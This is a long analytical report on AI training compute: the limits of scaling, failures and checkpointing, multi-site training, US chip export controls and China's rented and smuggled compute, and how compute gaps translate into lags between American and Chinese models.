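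The other way out is a larger batch, which gives extra chips something to do. A batch is a sample, and its average gradient is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters. Averaging more tokens reduces the noise, but once the estimate is good, more tokens add little. Engineers call the point where this starts to matter the critical batch size. A common approximation is

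steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch / batch)

Suppose 60 million tokens is the critical batch in the example. Quadrupling the batch to 240 million cuts the steps from a million to 625,000. With four times as many chips, each step still takes five seconds, so the run takes 36 days instead of 58. But it processes 150 trillion tokens instead of 60 trillion, so the operator pays for two and a half times as much computing to finish 22 days earlier.

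A follower with weaker chips meets this problem at a smaller scale. If it needs seven chips to do the work of one, each does a seventh of the arithmetic for the same batch, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. Both the leader and the follower are still far from the hard limit. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that latency would cap training runs at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, at least 15 times the largest run it thought feasible by 2030.

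### Failures

Chips, cables and memory break, and one broken part stops an ordinary training run. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. With ten times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip, there would be one about every 19 minutes.

To avoid starting again from the beginning, operators regularly save the state of the run, called a checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. A standard approximation for the best interval is

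time between saves = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

If each save stops the run for ten seconds and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is about eight minutes, and saving and repeating lost work take up roughly 4% of the time. With a failure every 19 minutes, the best interval shrinks to two and a half minutes and the share of time lost rises to 13%.

Restarting can waste far more time than that. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* assumes a failure every 18 minutes on such a machine, about 1.7 times Llama 3's failure rate per chip. If all the chips stop for ten minutes after each failure, they do useful work only 44% of the time. The paper's alternative divides the machine into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. After a failure, all the groups stop for three minutes, then 11 continue for seven minutes while the twelfth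 recovers. This raises the share of time spent on useful work to 80%.

The 80% figure was calculated rather than measured over a complete training run. In a single test on about 98,000 chips, a recovered group delayed the machine by about 100 seconds when it rejoined. Operators also have little basis for comparing methods of handling failures. *FailBench* (2026) tests eight of them on seven training designs and reports that no earlier published study had compared them on the same cluster under the same schedule of failures.

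Failures are a bigger problem for a follower that makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Matching Meta's 16,384 H100s would take about 33,000 Ascend 950s, and even if each were as reliable as an H100, the machine would fail every hour and a half. The extra optical links would cause more failures.

### The largest machines

Colossus 2 has the computing power of roughly 1.1 million H100s, about 14 times that of Huawei's Horinger campus. DeepSeek may soon have a machine about the size of Horinger. Megaobzor's *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek ordered 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a single data centre in Mongolia, presumably the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. Together the chips would peak at 160 exaflops on 8-bit numbers, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. The report is thinly sourced, and the order would take half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects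 Huawei to make in 2026, so delivery could take a while. DeepSeek reportedly wants the chips for inference.

The computing power of the world's largest AI machines grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, with roughly half the growth coming from more chips and half from faster ones. If that trend continued, the largest machine in 2030 would have 2 million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power. Starting from Colossus 2's present size, the same growth would give about 28 million H100-equivalents by mid-2030, so each of the 2 million chips would have to match 14 H100s. Nvidia's 2026 chips average about four H100-equivalents each, so chip speed would have to rise by around 40% a year, which is demanding but slower than the historical trend.

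If China's largest machine also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach Colossus 2's present size in late 2029. Huawei's output gives some reason to doubt that pace. Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and nearly twice as many in 2026, but half of the 2026 chips have slower memory. China could still put more of the chips in one place, leaving fewer for other users.

### Is a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030?

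In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That is 5,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. It estimated how large a run each constraint would allow, assuming that runs last between two and nine months:

| Constraint | Expected supply for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
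| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Two years later, Epoch AI's chip forecast still looks reasonable. Its central estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents for training is about what Epoch AI now expects Nvidia alone to make in 2028. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second, but by 2026 chips had become the main limit for American companies. Its estimate of 6 gigawatts for the training run also looks a little low beside EPRI's later central estimate of 9.5 gigawatts for the largest run of 2030.

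Colossus 2 could do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2% of the forecast, if it spent 100 days on one run at 40% of its 16-bit peak. If the trend continues, the largest machine in mid-2030 will be 25 times larger. It would need about 200 days to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or half that if it trained with 8-bit numbers. So the forecast remains plausible for the United States as long as the largest machine keeps growing at this rate and its owner is willing to use all of it for one run. Epoch AI assessed only technical feasibility, and noted that companies would have to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

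China would have a much harder time. A nine-month run of that size at 40% of the 8-bit peak needs about 11 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's very generous scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in all of 2030, so a single machine would need roughly 60% to 90% of that year's production.

### Training across several sites

An operator can also combine data centres that are far apart, mainly to draw on more than one power supply. Epoch AI thinks Google probably trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre, though these may have been close together. It also estimated that one American company might control a third of a 30-gigawatt national supply for AI in 2030 and use 80% of that share for one training run. The run would then have about 8 gigawatts, more than the 2 to 5 gigawatts Epoch AI expected from a single campus.

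Distance rules out some ways of dividing the work. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre, so splitting layers between sites that far apart would add two seconds to every pass through the trillion-parameter model, which requires 400 exchanges. Each step involves many passes. If each site keeps complete copies of the model, the sites only have to exchange gradients once per step.

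For that model, the gradients come to 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending them over a connection of 10 terabits a second takes 1.6 seconds, a serious delay in a five-second step unless the sites can keep calculating during the transfer. At 4 petabits a second, it takes 4 milliseconds. Epoch AI expected connections of 4 to 20 petabits a second to be in line with existing trends, enough for training runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and considered bandwidth a smaller obstacle than power.

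The operator has to pay for the fibre between sites and the equipment at both ends, and a fault at one site can delay the others. It can spend less on the connection by letting each site train its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps before averaging the copies. This cuts the traffic about a hundredfold, but the copies diverge, so the run may need more computing to produce an equally good model.

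China has less to gain from joining sites together, because it is short of chips rather than power. If Horinger and the two other Chinese sites that seem likely to match it worked on one run without any loss, they would have about 240,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a fifth of Colossus 2's total.

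## Export controls, smuggled chips and rented computing power

China has the electricity for very large AI computers but too few good chips to fill them. American export controls cause much of that shortage, but Chinese AI companies also have less money than American ones, and Beijing has rejected some chips that Washington was willing to sell.

### A ban that rests on a monopoly

A government can normally stop only its own companies from selling something, but the US controls also reach foreign companies because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines and software. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with that equipment falls under US law, so TSMC needs an American licence to send it to a Chinese company. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* attributes Washington's power over TSMC to the company's dependence on equipment from the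 United States and its allies.

Such a ban depends on ASML's monopoly. If China could buy equally good lithography machines elsewhere, the ban would do little except lose ASML a customer. An embargo on pumps and heat exchangers would fail because China makes its own. The ban also needs allied cooperation, because the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports.

Washington started with the machines that make chips and has worked its way towards the computing that chips provide.

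| Date | Control point | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chipmaking tools | US and Dutch governments block sales of EUV machines |
| October 2022 | Tools and finished chips | Licences for the best AI chips, computers containing them, and tools for advanced factories |
| October 2023 | Tools and finished chips | More tools, weaker chips and more countries |
| December 2024 | Memory and tools | Licences for HBM |
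| January 2025 | Foundries | Checks on who is behind an order for chips |
| April to August 2025 | Finished chips | Halt on H20 sales to China, then approval |
| January 2026 | Finished chips | Case-by-case licences for the H200 |
| November 2026 | Remote access | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

### Tools and memory

The October 2022 rule went much further than the 2015 US ban on selling certain processors to Chinese supercomputer centres. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, says they restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage".

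A factory's access to the restricted tools depends on whether it makes advanced chips. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) lists the tests. Logic chips count as advanced if their process is 16/14nm or below or their transistors are not flat. Flash memory counts at 128 layers or more, and DRAM counts if its cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or its density is above a set limit. SMIC's 7nm-class lines are well within the restricted range.

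A year after the first rule, BIS added more chipmaking tools to its export controls, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were getting goods through intermediaries.

The December 2024 rule extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarizes its aims as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The rule took effect on 2 December, but companies had until the end of the month to comply with parts of it. Samsung used that month to ship much of the stockpile that later kept Huawei's production going.

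### How BIS measures a chip

BIS decides which finished chips need a licence with a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Under the October 2023 rule, a chip with a score of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives a score of roughly 15,800. The score is the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

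A designer could get around a limit on each chip by selling several small chips in place of a big one. BIS therefore also divides the score by the area of the silicon, and the rule covers weaker chips if the result is high enough. This density test replaced a 2022 test based on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia had avoided the earlier restrictions by slowing the links while leaving the chips' computing speed almost unchanged.

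Neither test in the 2023 rule measures memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China after that rule, has limited processing power but fast memory, so it is poor for training but very good for generating answers (inference). City Journal's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China*, an opinion piece, says Nvidia had at least 1.3 million H20s meant for Chinese buyers and calculates that they would have been the largest block of inference chips in China.

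Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision that summer, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The shortage was already visible to users. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, admitted that its new Kimi K2 model was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a release to avoid similar problems, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Both companies published their models for anyone to download, so American hosting companies with plenty of Nvidia chips could serve the customers that the developers could not.

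### The H200, which Beijing refused

In January 2026 Washington went further and allowed sales of the much stronger H200 under individual licences. According to ServerNews, exporters must show that the sale does not leave American buyers short, Chinese customers must adopt procedures to comply with the export rules, and the chips must undergo independent testing in the United States. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Congress was becoming more interested in restricting cloud access in the same month.

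Very few of the chips arrived. The newsletter AI Central reports that Chinese customs officers received orders to block H200s that same month, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from selling them in China. The two governments also set conflicting conditions. The US wanted the chips to stay in China, while China told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad.

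Beijing has been somewhat flexible about American chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that officials told developers to use Chinese chips for inference while considering H200s for advanced research. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent received official exceptions to the restrictions on American chips during 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Beijing could also let in a large stock of H200s said to be in Hong Kong if the shortage got worse, according to Hindustan Times.

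### Renting what you cannot buy

A Chinese company can train a model on rented chips in another country. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips and planned to fly home with the finished model.

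Most lawyers thought renting computing power to Chinese companies was legal. The October 2023 rule barred shipments to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not mention renting. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. In May 2025 BIS dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it warned at the same time that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of forbidden military uses, but it did not ban the practice in general.

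The November 2026 rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" restricts remote access to computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes its central provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives companies with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. If the servers in Malaysia held the usual eight H100s each, the engineers were renting about three times that many.

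Splitting a job between sites does not avoid the limit, because linked data centres count as one. Chips already installed can also need a licence if a Chinese customer starts using them. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers an operator that trains a model itself and then supplies it to a Chinese company.

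The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people.

This exemption could matter a great deal. DayOne runs the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of the known Chinese renting of computing power takes place, and gets 69% of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* identifies this customer as probably ByteDance. A cluster that ranks videos can also train a language model, and an inspector would find it hard to tell from outside which job it was doing.

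BIS's legal basis for the rule is also open to question. BIS now says that the 2023 wording covered renting all along, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks as a surprise to everyone who relied on the earlier reading. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. A data-centre operator challenging the rule in court could use this history to support its case.

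### Where China's computing power comes from

The most complete recent breakdown is the Institute for Progress study of October 2026. It estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 8.8 million for 2027. ServerNews reports 1 million for foreign data centres in 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that smuggled chips make up about a fifth of the supply. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

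| Source | 2026 | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign data centres | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| Smuggled chips | about 0.9 million | 2.9 million, together with legal imports |
| Chinese chips and legal imports | about 2.7 million | 3.1 million, Chinese chips only |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |

The split for 2027 is based on the study's forecast that American designs will supply 65% of the total, and on the assumption that all the rented chips are American. Huawei's output in 2026 would account for about a third of the 2.7 million for that year. The rest consists of older Huawei chips, chips from Cambricon and other Chinese designers, and legal purchases from Nvidia. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI. These cards, normally used for gaming and design, fall just below the export limits.

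The study forecast that rented computing power would rise from 22% of China's supply to 32% by 2027. It came out a month before the remote-access rule, so the forecast is best read as an estimate of how much rented supply the rule could cut off.

Other counts differ considerably. A supply-side tally in April 2026 came to 2.7 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* then estimated that Chinese AI companies need 2.8 million for their work. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate involved a lot of guesswork and its author already knew the first result. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that rented computing power made up more than a third of the total. By November, it had used a new model and lowered its estimate to a fifth.

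Renting matters more for training than these shares suggest. ChinaTalk estimates that rented machines make up a third of the Chinese compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than most domestic ones.

### How uncertain the smuggling figures are

Nobody keeps records of successful smuggling, so its scale has to be estimated. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started with indictments and press investigations, which point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and added an allowance for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's legal and domestic supply was about 1.2 million at the time, so this range implies that smuggling provided from a fifth to more than half of the country's compute.

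Nanos and colleagues claim that Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts reached China, which would fit the upper part of that range. If each H100 and its share of the data centre draw 1,500 watts, 1.5 gigawatts would power a million H100s. Newer chips would do more computation with the same power.

Documents alone reveal very little of the smuggling. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. The Tom's Hardware article on the C4ADS investigation reports another $13.4 million of chips that moved through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, $13.4 million buys about 450 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median.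 The big consignments go through shell companies and large server orders, whose paperwork looks like ordinary trade.

The totals can also depend on definitions. TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary, in breach of the controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that these dies were equivalent to roughly a million H100s. Huawei sold the resulting chips as its own, so one analyst can count them as domestic production and another as evasion.

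The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which made foundries and packaging companies check their customers. It still let those companies themselves certify chips for Chinese designers without a licence, until the November 2026 rule ended that option. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have since begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

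Enforcement can work quickly against a single smuggling route. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export chips. China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries, so total smuggling probably fell by less.

### The first weeks of the remote-access rule

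The rule's early effects, including Tencent's slower training and the delay at Zhipu, seem to have fallen on the companies that were renting computing power. Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Alibaba's chief executive expects the company's shortage of computing power to get worse over the next two years, and its Qwen models will increasingly train on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Tencent and others are likely to spend much more on Chinese chips in 2027.

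Large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can wait out a shortage of computing power because they have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, profits from other businesses and priority access to the best Chinese processors. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu have none of these advantages and need new models to attract investors, so a year-long shortage could permanently damage them.

Data centres elsewhere in Asia now have spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. This is better evidence than statements by Chinese companies, which might blame the rule for delays with other causes. But some of the retreat began before the rule. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after American officials expressed concern. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied for 1.12 million H200s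 for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but BIS had returned the applications without acting on them.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. This should make smuggling harder, but it does nothing about renting, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. The US government is criminally investigating Megaspeed, an intermediary that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

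ChinaTalk models how long the rule will delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of training compute. In its model, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops. The six-month delay in the article's title therefore depends on the rule stopping roughly half. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed how it was written, and President Trump has since pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned during an unresolved scandal over diverted chips and espionage. Chinese companies might also rent computing power in Virginia, because the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States.

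### Do the controls backfire?

Supporters argue that the controls gain time while China is least able to replace what it loses. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and calculated that it would still produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The 2026 share is close to Epoch AI's later estimate. The Institute for Progress is more pessimistic about Huawei. Its figures, as cited by David Feith of the Hudson Institute, put 2026 production at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei and 6.89 million for the United States, so Huawei would make 1% to 2% of the American total.

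While chip factories are full, each refusal also leaves more chips for American buyers. An earlier paper from the Institute for Progress estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether compute is measured in 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also calls the controls a great success and wants the gaps in them closed. It competes with the Chinese companies that would lose out, but the production figures do not rely on its claims.

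Critics say the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers and money they would otherwise have struggled to get. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. The bank UBS thinks they could supply nearly 90% in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

Market shares are poor evidence for this, though, because they can rise without anyone making more chips. If Chinese companies buy 40 domestic chips and 60 foreign ones, and the foreign supply falls to 5, the domestic share rises from 40% to 89% while they get less than half as many chips overall.

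Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025 even as overall chip investment fell slightly, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. Udinmwen's *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (June 2026) describes a $295 billion government plan for data centres that would run mostly on Chinese chips. The recent rise in Chinese chip prices also gives Huawei and Cambricon more to spend on research.

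It is harder to show that the controls caused this. Beijing's funding for chips, which should come to well over $150 billion by 2030, began in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls. Stronger evidence against the critics came in 2026, when Washington offered Chinese companies Nvidia's H200, a far better chip than Huawei's, and Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect its own industry. If Beijing was determined to reserve the market anyway, selling more chips would have done little to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. A critic can reply that Beijing learned from four years of American restrictions not to depend on Nvidia, and that the offer came too late to change its mind. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues along these lines that American companies have lost the Chinese market and that Washington should avoid damaging their position in the rest of the world.

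The refusal is awkward for supporters too, since it suggests that Beijing considered the shortage bearable, at least while its companies could still rent computing power abroad. A lack of money may hold these companies back as much as a lack of chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, and Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told a congressional committee that Chinese developers are short of both compute and capital. Without any controls, they would have bought more chips, but still far fewer than their American rivals.

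A ban on finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while the bans on tools and memory limit how many of those customers it can supply. Until about 2028, low yields at SMIC and limited memory from CXMT will probably keep Chinese output so low that extra demand mostly raises prices. The critics' argument is about the years after 2030 and depends on whether the new money produces working lithography machines and usable HBM. If it does, Washington will lose the monopoly its controls rely on, including the controls on chips that Chinese companies would still like to buy.

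## How a gap in computing power becomes a gap between models

Export controls have helped keep Chinese AI companies short of chips, yet their best models trail American ones by only about six and a half months. The Institute for Progress estimates that America has a 16-fold advantage in compute, even counting the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The lag is short partly because models improve with each doubling of compute, and a 16-fold advantage is only four doublings. Followers can also copy part of what the leader spent money to learn.

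### Turning a ratio into months

Developers can improve a model by using more chip time or by finding better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. Effective compute combines the two. A company that uses four times as many operations as last year, with algorithms that are three times as efficient, has increased its effective compute 12-fold.

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the follower has 1/R as much. The follower is then where the leader was before its last R-fold increase:

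lag in months = 12 × ln R / ln g

The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage would by itself give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The formula gives the same lead when R is 16 and g is about 13. This is only an arithmetic check, since the institute based its estimate on how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past. A g of 13 is plausible, though. The compute in the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year, so algorithms would have to become roughly three times as efficient each year to make up the rest.

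| Leader's advantage (R) | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 13 | Lag if g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 7 | 21 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 16 | 30 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| 25 | 35 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 50 months | 22 months | 14 months |

With g at 13, each further doubling of the gap adds only about three months. So it makes little difference whether the right ratio is seven to one, as in Epoch AI's count of installed compute, or 25 to one, as in its comparison of Nvidia's and Huawei's output. Because the relationship is logarithmic, American developers would also lose only about three months of their lead if they gave up half their compute.

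The growth rate matters more and is harder to estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. That implies a g of about 3 to 10, and a 16-fold advantage would then give a lead of 14 to 29 months. The difference in growth rates also explains how Huawei can be four years behind in chips while Chinese models are about half a year behind. Chip output grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much more slowly than effective compute.

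The formula assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms, spend the same share of their compute on training and grow at the same rate. It leaves out data and talent, except where they improve algorithms. If the follower's effective compute grew only eightfold a year while the leader's grew 13-fold, the follower would need 16 months to reach the leader's present level, and the ratio between the two would rise from 16 to 26 in a year.

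### How far behind are Chinese models?

To measure the lag, researchers take the best Chinese model's test scores and find when an American model first scored as high. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months, across dozens of tests. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one scale, finds an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152 on this scale, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released ten days earlier, scored 144.6. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores don't overlap.

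Part of the swing between four and 14 months comes from release dates. The lag grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops, so a measurement made just after a big Chinese release will make the lag look shorter than it usually is.

Two government testing bodies have reached opposite conclusions about whether Chinese models are catching up with American ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, a US government testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and found the gap widening. The Decoder adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index shows a fairly constant gap. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months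 behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two bodies probably test different mixes of skills, which would affect their estimates because Chinese models are much closer in some skills than in others. CAISI, for example, found V4 nearly level in mathematics but well behind in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development.

The Next Web (2026) gives a much smaller figure, reporting from Stanford's AI Index that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has "collapsed to 2.7%". This seems to come from the ratings on Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464. The percentage means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer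 the American answer about 56% of the time. Such a narrow lead in popularity is compatible with a lag of several months on hard problems.

All these measurements date models by their public release. ChinaTalk thinks this understates the American lead by about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

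### Cheaper algorithms

Repeating a result takes fewer resources than getting it first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers released similar models within months, some with several times less training compute.

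MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has tried to measure this effect in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls once some model has reached it. The median estimate is a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The author expects perhaps 20-fold over the next year. These figures are far higher than the threefold gain in the earlier check, which concerns the leader's progress to levels no model has reached before.

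If a follower made 20-fold catch-up gains a year and its training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, it would close a 16-fold gap in seven and a half months, which is close to the measured lag. But this explanation is not independent of distillation. Many of the later, cheaper models probably trained on the outputs of earlier ones, so the 20-fold estimate already includes some of distillation's effect.

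Chinese companies have also developed their own efficient methods. Chan describes DeepSeek's sparse attention, which needs less computing and memory than standard attention. Zhipu has adopted it too. Moonshot developed another kind of attention that handles up to a million tokens with far fewer computing resources.

Such methods don't give China a lasting advantage, because its companies publish many of them and American developers can use them too. Epoch AI doubts that spillovers between developers can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. There is also little reason to expect developers with fewer chips to find better algorithms faster, since they can run fewer experiments. Having fewer chips gives them a reason to look for ways to save compute, but American companies now can't get enough chips either, so they have a strong reason too.

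*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of all developers using compute more efficiently. The "access effect" makes a given capability affordable to more developers, and the "performance effect" gives each developer a better model for the same money. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already used both terms for the effects of methods that need less training data.

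Suppose a capability requires 1,000 units of effective compute, efficiency improves tenfold a year, and one developer can afford 100 units of hardware while another can afford 10. The larger developer gets the capability after one year and the smaller one after two. By then the larger developer has 10,000 units of effective compute and may have capabilities that nobody had at the start.

More efficient algorithms spread a dangerous capability without removing the leader's advantage. The developer with the most computing power usually discovers the capability first and has some time to prepare defences before others get it. With g at 13 and a 16-fold gap in computing power, that lead would be about a year, but copying has cut it to about half that.

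### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can take much less computing than reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has to write about 100 answers to get one good example, while a stronger model may supply one at the first attempt. The stronger model also generates its answers on American chips, which leaves Chinese chips free for other uses, as CNAS (2026) points out. Once one Chinese developer has improved its model this way, others can distil from that model.

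Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one test of the effect. A small DeepSeek model was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's best model, and its score on a mathematics exam rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The Institute for Progress used experiments like this to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the 13-month lag. Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the gap in computing power, halving it has the same effect as having four times as many chips (the square root of 16).

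The estimate extrapolates far from little evidence, since a big improvement in a small model doesn't show how much distillation helps a leading one. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but he has worked with the Institute for Progress, so his view is not independent confirmation.

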